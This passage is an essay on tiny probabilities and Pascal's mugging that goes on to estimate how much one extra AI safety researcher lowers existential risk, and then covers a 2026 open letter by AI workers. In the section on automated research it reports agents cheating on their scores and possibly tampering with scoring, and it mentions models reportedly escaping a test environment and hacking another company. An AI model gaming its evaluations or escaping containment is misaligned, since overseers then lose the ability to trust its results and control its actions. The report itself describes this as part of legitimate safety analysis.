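The main reason for wanting a cut-off below which chances are ignored is a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed it informally. A stranger asks Ana for a little money and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days. She doesn't believe him, but she can't be certain he is lying. If she thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him brings an expected thousand happy days. If she says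 the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Unless her estimate falls as fast as his promises grow, he will eventually promise enough to make paying him look worthwhile.

Hardly anyone thinks she should pay. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defend discounting, which lets her treat the stranger's offer as worth nothing.

They can also point out that a common defence of maximising expected value doesn't apply here. The defence is that over many ordinary gambles, a person's average result is very likely to be close to the expected value, so maximising it is a good policy. But if Ana met a different mugger every day for 80 years, each with an independent one in a quadrillion chance of being honest, the chance that any of them would pay is about 1 in 34 billion, so she would almost certainly do better by keeping her money.

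People also seem to ignore small chances without acting foolishly. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen explains that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cut-off for ignoring a chance at 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people don't worry about. Condorcet used a similar argument to choose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose different figures.

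Under Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, Ana would keep her interceptor, but Monton's is so low that she would launch it. A cut-off that low makes the collective failure unlikely among people now alive. If all eight billion of them could together prevent an otherwise certain disaster, the average share would be one in eight billion, which is 250,000 times his cut-off. But a low cut-off also gives less protection from muggers. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance is twice Monton's cut-off, so his rule alone wouldn't excuse Ana from paying.

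### Small chances that people act on

Many precautions address chances that Buffon would have ignored. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis gives the example of engine failure on airliners. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying. Airliners can fly on the remaining engine, and pilots practise for a failure in simulators and plan before each flight for one during take-off. Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million per flight. One pilot's preparation can only reduce that chance by less than one in a million, but nobody thinks a pilot who prepares carefully has fallen for Pascal's mugging.

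Lewis says much the same about building inspections and voting in large elections. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly finds it hard to dismiss efforts to protect the distant future because the probabilities are small without also dismissing seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors.

Lewis limits his claim to chances of about one in a million or higher, and he allows that different rules might apply at one in 10⁶⁰. He also accepts that airlines may spend too much on safety. But if they do, it is because the precautions cost more than the expected harm they prevent, and finding that out still requires multiplying the probability of the harm by its size.

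Some of Lewis's readers object less to the size of the chance the mugger offers than to the lack of evidence for it. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's possible paths from observations, whereas Ana's one in a quadrillion is a guess that might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. One reader adds that there might equally well be an "anti-mugger" who will reward her for refusing, and that she has no reason to take the stranger more seriously. In practice this objection seems a better defence than a cut-off, because it lets Ana refuse to pay and still launch her interceptor. It doesn't help with gambles whose tiny probabilities are known, and philosophers can always stipulate that they are.

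### One risk or many

A cut-off also needs a rule about what counts as one chance. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignores chances below one in a hundred thousand, and treats each crossing as a separate chance, has no reason to look. But if they cross one road a day for 80 years without looking, they have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured.

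Outcomes can be divided in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated a 1 in 30 risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years, which is far above any of the proposed cut-offs. If that risk is spread evenly over the roughly 876,600 hours in a century, the chance in any one hour is about 1 in 26 million. Kosonen says that ignoring the whole risk because each hour's part is tiny would be mad, but that it is difficult to see how the simplest kind of discounting can avoid doing so.

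The same problem arises with donations. By Kosonen's figures, $10,000 spent on asteroid detection lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 33 quadrillion, which is too small to count under Monton's cut-off. If the effect is proportional to the money, a single gift of $165,000 would just reach the cut-off, but if the same sum were split into 17 smaller gifts, each would be ignored.

Discounting can also make preferences go round in a circle. In one of Kosonen's examples, a donor ignores any chance below 2% (she admits that this is implausibly high) and compares three gifts:

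- Gift A lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%.
- Gift B lowers it from 5% to 4% and saves one life.
- Gift C leaves it at 5% and saves two lives.

She prefers B to A, because she ignores the one-percentage-point difference between them and B saves an extra life. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But she prefers A to C, because a difference of two points is large enough to count, so whichever gift she chooses, she prefers another.

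Other versions have other problems. Someone who excludes unlikely possibilities will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, as Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory*. They will also be indifferent between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one. An engineer who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would see no point in reducing a reactor's risk of meltdown from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200 million.

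Kosonen considers a better version, tail discounting, which ranks all of a choice's possible results and ignores only the very best and very worst. It deals with the problem of the pandemic's hours, but someone who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise discounting procedure either gives tiny chances of huge gains too much weight or leads to circular preferences.

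### Counting the chances together

In response to the road-crossing example, Monton and Smith think a person should judge similar choices together, and should not discount the small chances if their total is above the cut-off. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also considers the whole series of choices to which a decision belongs, and concludes that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value.

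Kosonen considers extending the idea from one person's choices to a group's. On this view, Ana should ask whether the million owners together have a large enough chance to count, and since they do, she should launch. The extension doesn't oblige anyone to pay the mugger. Even if a million people paid him, the chance that any of them got their happy days would still be tiny, because it would depend for all of them on whether he has magical powers.

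However, the view makes Ana's decision depend on how many other people have interceptors, which seems irrelevant. Under this view, she should not launch if she is the only person with an interceptor, because the total chance would be one in a million, but she should launch if 999,999 other people have them too. Her own launch saves an expected 8,000 lives in both cases. It is also unclear whose choices to count. Kosonen mentions small children, animals and possible aliens, and points out that leaving any group out can create the same collective failure between that group and everyone else.

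A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Kosonen's argument asks why someone who cares only about welfare should consider the group's chance. Ana can't choose for the others, and the group's chance isn't part of the description of either of her options. Kosonen offers several possible justifications. Rule-consequentialists, who follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, would presumably tell Ana to launch. So would people who think an act is better if it gives them better news about what will happen, as long as the other owners reason enough like Ana that her launching is a sign they will launch too.

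Kosonen's argument doesn't depend on any of these working. If there is no good way to count chances together, discounting leads to collective disasters, which makes it implausible. If there is one, a person's tiny chance of making a difference is no excuse for ignoring it when the group's chance is large. The commenter doubts that the collective disasters matter much, since nobody gets to choose what rule everyone else follows. But this reply is weak in Ana's case, where the rule makes each owner's own decision worse, as well as the group's result.

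Even the whole group's chance of preventing an impact can be very small. Lewis puts the rate of "planet killer" impacts at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, so no programme could remove a larger risk. Someone who ignores chances below one in a hundred thousand could therefore ignore these asteroids even after adding everyone's efforts together. Yet at today's population, the expected loss is between 800 and 8,000 lives a century, which may or may not justify the price of a better telescope.

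### Fifty thousand offers from the devil

If tiny chances always count, it seems that Ana must accept any gamble with a big enough prize. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is surprisingly hard to avoid. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a tenth of a percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the owner dies that night.

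According to Beckstead and Thomas, every theory of such gambles has at least one of three unpleasant features:

- *Recklessness.* It recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain.
- *Timidity.* It sometimes permits refusing an improvement of any size in order to avoid a minute drop in probability.
- *Non-transitivity.* It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

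A cut-off leads to timidity. Suppose the dying person ignores chances below one in 100,000 but otherwise maximises their expected years of life. They accept the first 11,507 offers and refuse the next, although it is the same kind of improvement as the others. By then their ticket fails 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the cut-off has done little to prevent recklessness either.

Another way to be timid is to cap how valuable extra years can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this less plausible for other goods and especially for harms, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also argue that, under timid theories, which act is best now can depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can influence. Kosonen reports a related result by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, that anyone who rejects recklessness must either let such distant events affect their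 choices or sometimes prefer a gamble that is no more likely than the alternative to reach any given level of value and less likely to reach some.

Reckless theories also have serious problems. They rank even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any certain finite reward, and when the possible rewards have no upper limit, they conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

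The paradox gives Ana little reason to stay at home. It depends on payoffs that grow without limit, whereas her decision involves eight billion lives and a one-in-a-million chance. Even in a theory that limits how much value an outcome can have, the limit could easily be high enough for her launch to be worth $100. She can therefore be confident about the asteroid without first settling how to answer the devil.

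### Wanting to be the one who helps

Ignoring Ana's chance is also odd because the collision itself is not unlikely, even though she is very unlikely to be the one who prevents it. If half a million others launch, the chance of a collision is 50%, and her launch lowers it to 49.9999%. Someone who ignored only unlikely outcomes would ignore neither a hit nor a miss, since both are quite likely. The cut-off excludes her launch only if she applies it to the difference she makes herself.

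Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that caring about one's own difference is not the same as caring about how good the world is. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wants above all to make a big difference, he should hope for the severe landslide, even though 13 more people die in it. His hope does no harm, because he can't choose how bad the landslide is.

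It can do damage when he is uncertain about the results of his choices and averse to risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of something to a gamble with the same average. Greaves and colleagues call this attitude difference-making risk aversion when it applies to the good a person does himself. In their main example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. Safe saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, equivalent to losing half a life. Risky saves either nobody or four people, with equal chances. The two Risky projects are linked, so that if both men choose Risky, one will save four people and the other nobody.

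| Total good, in lives | Renzo chooses Safe | Renzo chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Rio chooses Safe | 3 | 1.5 or 5.5 |
| Rio chooses Risky | 1.5 or 5.5 | 4 |

Suppose each man values his own achievement at the square root of the number of lives he saves, a common way to represent risk aversion. Safe is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, to each man, while Risky is worth half of √4, which is 1. Both choose Safe, and together they save three lives. If both had chosen Risky, they would certainly have saved four.

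Talking to each other wouldn't help while they have these preferences. If Rio knew that Renzo would choose Risky, he would still choose Safe, because Risky would give him a 50% chance of saving nobody himself. Someone risk-averse about the total number of lives saved would choose Risky in that situation, because it guarantees four, whereas Safe would save either 1.5 or 5.5.

Another of their examples involves only one person, Ana. A coin toss will decide how good the world is, and she can do nothing or perform one of two acts.

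| Goodness of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First act | 20 | 10 |
| Second act | 10 | 30 |

The first act adds 10 however the coin lands. The second adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. With the square-root rule, Ana prefers the first act, at 3.16 to 2.74. But the first gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and the second gives it an even chance of 10 or 30, so anyone who cares only about the world should prefer the second. With this rule, she would keep choosing the first act until the 30 rose to 40. (Greaves and colleagues say 22.5, but that doesn't fit their own figures.)

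*Better difference-making views* suggests several ways to avoid such results. One is to stop matching results by how the coin lands. For instance, Ana could compare the worse result of each act with the worse result of doing nothing, and the better with the better. The first act then adds 10 to both results, while the second adds 10 to the worse and 20 to the better, so she chooses the second. This change alone wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, who would both still choose Safe.

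Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with such preferences really want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone who pays for bed nets may save children from malaria, whereas someone who gives the same money to prevent human extinction will almost certainly have changed nothing. They report that Monton, for this reason, argues that maximising expected value in such cases isn't rational for an altruist. If the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, Greaves and colleagues find it hard to see how a person could get more of it by choosing what is worse for the people they want to help, though they don't claim that wanting a meaningful life is wrong. If all the owners launch, eight billion people will live, although 999,999 of the owners will have spent $100 on an interceptor that hits nothing.

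## One more AI safety researcher: estimates of what a career changes

The owner of an interceptor can calculate her chance of stopping the asteroid from the number of paths it might be on, but someone choosing a career can rarely calculate their effect so simply. Suppose Ana is about to graduate and is considering working on AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from causing disasters, the worst of which would be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. She wants to know how much one more person would lower the risk.

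Some people dismiss the idea as a Pascal's mugging, since Ana would be giving up other things for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The relevant probability is that she averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe only sets an upper limit on that probability, so the common reply that the risk is not tiny does not answer the objection. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a mugger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for Ana's wallet. She should keep her wallet, because paying him will almost certainly not affect whether the asteroid hits.

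The reply works better for decisions a government makes. If the risk is high and a large research programme could cut it by several percentage points, funding the programme is nothing like paying the mugger. The programme's staff can't all have negligible effects, for the same reason that a million chicken purchases can't. But Ana might still join at a point where one more person adds very little.

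Some people think her chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough because so much about AI is still undecided, and because she is probably no more than four introductions away from any president or head of an AI company. But the number of introductions is little guide to how much influence she would have. If each of the four links has a 1 in 10 chance of passing her argument on, the probability that it reaches the president is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability is 1 in 100 million. She must then multiply either figure by the chance that hearing the argument would lead the president to avert a catastrophe.

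Ana might also cause a catastrophe. The mugger can only help or do nothing, but a researcher's work can go wrong and raise the risk. Ana therefore needs to subtract the probability that she causes a catastrophe from the probability that she averts one. Most estimates start with the probability of averting a catastrophe and leave the probability of causing one for later.

### Three models in microdooms

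A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,000 lives in expectation, the same as launching one interceptor. Three simple models from 2023, which their author called extremely naive, estimate how many microdooms one AI safety worker averts. All three start from a field of 350 people.

The first assumes that 100,000 workers would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in total, and that every doubling of the workforce lowers it by the same amount. The reduction achieved by n workers is then 20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more worker adds about

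20 ÷ ln(100,000) ÷ n = 20 ÷ 11.5 ÷ 350 ≈ 0.005 percentage points,

or about 50 microdooms.

In the second model, which is linear, growth from 350 workers to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms.

The third assumes that the existing 350 workers are already lowering the risk by 10 points, and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution in which a tenth of them do nine-tenths of the good. The median worker averts 31 microdooms, and one at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, which is 10 points divided by 350 people. It looks like the most encouraging result of the three, but it is an average effect, and Ana needs the marginal effect.

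In the logarithmic model, the first 350 workers contribute 10.2 points, almost the same total as in the Pareto model. That is an average of 291 microdooms each, but the 351st worker adds only 50. If returns diminish in this way, someone who took 286 microdooms as the value of joining would overestimate it almost sixfold.

The logarithmic model oddly implies that the second person ever to work on AI safety lowered the risk by 1.2 percentage points, as much as the last 50,000 of the 100,000 would. More importantly, the 20 points are a guess. If 100,000 workers would lower the risk by only 2 points, Ana's estimated contribution falls from 50 microdooms to 5.

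### How many people already work on it?

The figure of 350 is out of date. A count of AI safety organisations in September 2025 found about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. With 1,100 workers, one more person's contribution is about 16 microdooms under the logarithmic model. The technical side had been growing by 21% a year. If the whole field has grown at that rate since, it now has about 1,300 people, and one more person's contribution falls to about 13 microdooms.

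The 2025 count was rough because it missed several Chinese institutes, as well as academics who don't work for a recognised safety organisation. It also put 25 people at OpenAI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) put about 200 there and about 373 at four AI companies combined, or 3.4% of their staff. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

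A wider definition gives a larger field. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. If that means 3,000, the model gives Ana slightly less than 6 microdooms. Even a field of 20,000 would leave her with 0.9 microdooms, or about 7,000 lives. A larger field reduces her estimated effect, but her work still matters in a field of a few thousand if the model's other assumptions are right.

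### The estimate of $5 million a year

In 2026 a first-year university student published a deliberately sceptical estimate of how much good a career in AI safety does. The student compared it with donating to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for those that save the most lives per dollar, and concluded that the career does more good unless the person could instead donate about $5.1 million a year until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

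The main inputs were these:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
2. Each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts that chance by 5% of its size.
3. Someone who graduates in 2029 has 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. Allowing for inexperience, they do as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years, while the whole field does 15,000 researcher-years.
4. Only 30% of this work is additional, because somebody else might have filled the post.
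5. A catastrophe would cost 90 billion lives, of which about eight billion belong to people now alive. The rest belong to future generations, after allowing for a 2% chance per generation that something else wipes out humanity and a 50% chance that civilisation recovers from the AI catastrophe.
6. Saving a life through GiveWell's charities costs $4,000. This rises to about $5,400 because AGI might soon end poverty anyway, or kill the people whom the donations had saved.

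The published total of $13.6 million, at $4,000 per life, equals 3,400 lives. At $5,400 per life, the total would be $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year over the 3.6 years.

The second half of that calculation is easy to reproduce, but the figure of 3,400 lives is not. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is 1.7 ÷ 15,000 ÷ ln(2), or about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 5% and by 0.75% gives a reduction of 0.061 microdooms, and 30% of that is 0.018 microdooms. With 90 billion lives at stake, the career saves about 1,700 people in expectation, half the published number. The matching donation is then about $2.5 million a year.

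The student doesn't say how much research had already been done, so it is hard to be sure where the other half comes from. The calculator may add up what the field achieves over about three doublings and assign the newcomer a proportional share. That gives 3,300 lives, which is close. If so, the headline figure is another average effect that looks like a marginal one.

The student had also wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had misdated the group's forecast of when AGI would arrive, giving January 2026 instead of January 2023. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where 0.75% came from and thought other numbers were likely to be wrong. The student now endorses the estimate only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

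The first error weakened the student's case, since correcting it makes the career look 33 times as valuable. But it shows how easily one of these inputs can be wrong by that much while the result still looks reasonable.

Expert and forecaster opinions provide some evidence about the first input. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, 89 forecasters with good records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. When 2,778 AI researchers answered a similar question, their median answer was 5% and their mean about 9%. The allowance for inexperience is based on data from Norwegian universities, where the less prolific half of researchers produced 15% of the output.

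The second input, the 5%, has no comparable support. It comes from an online comment on an earlier estimate, which supposed that doubling the effort might lower the risk by 5–10%. Nobody has measured this effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since such a catastrophe happens once or never and there is no world without the research to compare with ours. Researchers can test whether a technique makes today's models lie less often, but those tests don't show how much it lowers the chance of a disaster with a much more capable system. That reduction could be close to zero. The share of work that is additional, the chance of recovery and the risk to each future generation are also guesses.

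### Would someone else take the post?

The student's 30% stands for replaceability, which depends heavily on the kind of job. Most new technical researchers enter the field through fellowships lasting a few months, and many of these accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish one in 2026, about twice the size of the entire field in the 2025 count. If Ana takes the last place and the next applicant would have done 90% as much with it, she adds only the remaining 10%.

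Yet many fellowships leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ana's place would otherwise stay empty, and an 80% chance that it would go to the person who is 90% as good. On average, she then adds 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28% of the value of her work, close to the student's guess.

The student's evidence for the guess is weaker than this. MATS, a large fellowship, reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people who go on to do research is growing only 1.25-fold. The student took this to mean that newcomers are not fully replaceable, but it could just as easily mean that more people are competing for each post.

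Senior people are much scarcer. Organisations have plenty of promising beginners but few researchers to supervise them, so they tend to hire only people who can already work alone. A good research manager may therefore add several juniors' work as well as their own. Experienced heads of operations are also hard to find, and only a few dozen people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. The additional share could be well over 100% for some of these jobs, though most of them are not suitable for new graduates like Ana.

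### Work that raises the risk

Some people in the field believe that much past safety research did more harm than good. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money and speeds up the development of more dangerous systems. Work on today's models may also draw talent away from problems that matter only for later ones. Researchers who want to please their employers may reassure politicians too early, or publish a discovery that others can misuse. Warning people can also backfire, and the physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies now building the most powerful systems.

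Defenders of the field reply that extinction is clearly bad, so people trying to prevent it should reduce the risk more often than they increase it. That may be true, but the chance of doing harm can still cancel most or all of the expected benefit. If Ana's work has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, she keeps 40% of the benefit she would expect if her work were certain to lower the risk. If the harmful outcome is twice as large as the good one, she keeps 10%. If it is more than about 2.3 times as large, her career does more harm than good in expectation, and counting future generations multiplies that harm.

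This makes the sign of her effect a more urgent question than its size. The research group Rethink Priorities has a model of a small AI safety project whose default settings give a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. These are only defaults, but they make the possibility of harm explicit. One commenter on the student's estimate suggested that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of how earlier work did harm and how their own would avoid it. Such a theory would be more useful to Ana than another percentage, because it might change which job she takes.

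### When AI does the research

The value of one more human researcher also depends on how much of the work AI can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve other AI models. They chose ten common faults, such as deception and flattery, each with public benchmarks (standard tests). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, looked at the scores and tried again.

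Twenty-eight people with experience of AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. Thirty automated runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

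The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. But the agents cost much less to run. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $128, not counting the computers that train the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200. If Ana planned to invent training methods for faults that are easy to measure, there may be little left for her to do by 2029.

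In the logarithmic model, AI's effect on the value of one more researcher depends on whether it makes human researchers more productive or works without them. If AI makes every human researcher ten times as productive, Ana, the 1,101st researcher, still adds one part in 1,100 to the total effort, so her marginal effect is still 16 microdooms. If AI agents instead do the work of 10,000 extra researchers without human help, the field is effectively 11,100 strong, and her marginal effect falls to 1.6 microdooms.

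The value of one more researcher could also rise. The agents need benchmarks to score themselves against, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults have none. They worry that some faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days, which makes every test slow, and that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability. A researcher who found a good way to measure such a fault would enable thousands of cheap agents to work on it. The agents also need monitoring. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often re-running the same method to get a better score by luck. This was mild, and none of the attempts that Chen and colleagues finally reported involved it, but they expect that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself.

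So Ana has some reason to prefer work that is hard to measure, though she would also find it hardest to tell whether she was helping with that work. The agents may have learned to do it too by the time she graduates.

### How far the answer moves

The table applies some of these doubts to the student's model, using the marginal calculation. It counts only people alive today and keeps the cost of saving a life through donations at $5,400. From the third row on, each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

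| Assumptions | Net chance of averting catastrophe | Lives saved | Matching donation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 25%, with the student's other inputs | 1 in 1.6 million | 5,000 | $7.4 million |
| Risk of 0.75%, as published | 1 in 54 million | 150 | $220,000 |
| Risk of 0.38% | 1 in 110 million | 75 | $110,000 |
| A doubling of research cuts the risk by 1%, not 5% | 1 in 500 million | 15 | $22,000 |
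| Only 10% of the work is additional | 1 in 1.6 billion | 5 | $7,500 |
| A 30% chance of doing equal harm | 1 in 4 billion | 2 | $3,000 |

The chance in the second row is about the same as the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, 1 in 60 million. People who think voting is worthwhile can't dismiss the career as a Pascal's mugging just because its chance of success is that small, although they have better evidence about the chance for a vote.

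In the last row, someone who could spare $5,000 a year would save more lives by donating it than through a career in AI safety. Counting future generations multiplies the last two columns by about 11, which raises the matching donation to $34,000 a year, an amount some well-paid graduates could still afford. None of the assumptions in that row is absurd. There is no evidence for either the 1% per doubling or the 5%.

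The microdoom models give far higher estimates than any of these rows. With 1,100 workers, the logarithmic model gave 16 microdooms, or 1 in 62,500, more than 800 times the student's 0.018. Most of the difference comes from how much a doubling is assumed to lower the risk. Doubling the workforce lowers it by 1.2 percentage points in the logarithmic model, while doubling research lowers it by 0.0375 points in the student's model, or 32 times less. The short career accounts for another factor of eight, and the discount for replaceability accounts for a factor of a little over three.

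### Should anyone take such numbers literally?

The estimate can change by a factor of 2,500 when reasonable people change four inputs. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky warned about estimates like this. He objects to ranking options by a formula full of guesses, even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. One of his examples is the claim that charities working against human extinction must be the best because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

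Karnofsky's simplest example compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. He describes a beer-rating website that adjusts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. With this method, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

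The ten imaginary reviews do the job of a prior, meaning what one believed before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky applies the same idea to charities. Suppose the value of actions like this one usually lies around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody produces an estimate of X. The best guess is then an average of 0 and X, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. If the estimate is so rough that its standard deviation is also X, its weight is 1/X² and the prior's is 1, so the best guess is

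(X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Larger estimates therefore count for less, which resolves the problem of Pascal's mugging.

It is less clear that this argument defeats the case for Ana's career, because it depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. The inputs to a career estimate multiply together, so it is more natural to treat the errors as factors, and GiveWell notes that the method also works on logarithms. Suppose Ana believes that a career aimed at doing good typically saves ten lives, give or take a factor of ten, and a model with the same margin of error gives 1,000. The adjusted middle estimate is 100. If the model had given 100,000, the adjusted estimate would be 1,000. A bigger claim still raises the estimate, though by less than the model implies.

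The prior is also open to dispute. Karnofsky admits that it isn't obvious whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, other health charities or charities in general. Ana could compare herself with the average scientist or with people who have tried to prevent other disasters, and her answer would depend on which she chose. In Karnofsky's experience, the more GiveWell looks into a charity's figures, the more unjustified optimism it finds. AI safety researchers get much less feedback than health charities, which can count the children who survive, so they have fewer chances to find and correct that optimism.

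By contrast, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that because any model might be flawed, a person shouldn't trust one that produces an extremely low probability. Giving a debatable claim a chance of less than one in a million usually shows great overconfidence. This is a fair warning to someone who is certain that safety research is useless, but it doesn't apply to the claim that Ana in particular will avert a catastrophe, or to the claim that her vote will decide an election. A person can be quite unsure whether the field helps and still think the chance that one member makes the difference is far below one in a million.

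Karnofsky advises preferring estimates with better evidence behind them, and Ana can easily get some evidence. She could find out whether there are empty places by applying for a fellowship, and a few months in one would give her some idea of whether she is nearer the middle of the field (31 microdooms in the Pareto model) or the top tenth (269). She would still not know how much a doubling of research lowers the risk.

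## One signature and one small campaign group: acting with others on AI risk

People without a career in AI safety can also affect the risk from AI by signing letters, supporting campaign groups and phoning their representatives. These take much less time, but each person is again one of many. Suppose Ana works at a large AI company, and in July 2026 a colleague sends her a letter that hundreds of people in the industry have already signed.

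The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

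Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the open letter as a request for help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. This is more accurate than some of the coverage, which made it sound like a demand for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people signed because the wording let them agree that the world should prepare without agreeing that it was time to slow down or on how bad the danger is.

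The letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day it was published. By 2 August it had 1,324, the figure that Willison, another blogger, gives. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

### What followed the letter and what it caused

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. On the day of publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

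The evidence that the letter caused all of this is poor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that Altman had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. OpenAI was therefore partly endorsing its own text. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the letter, so his company's support is not surprising either.

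There were other causes too. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive had backed him. To know what the letter added, one would have to know what companies and officials would have done without it after the same breach and proposal.

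The letter did clearly produce a public list of names, so an employee who had only suspected that colleagues were worried could now count them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge of a possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Google and OpenAI employees had the same aim in a different letter, about military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that a strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

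### A hundred people in a square

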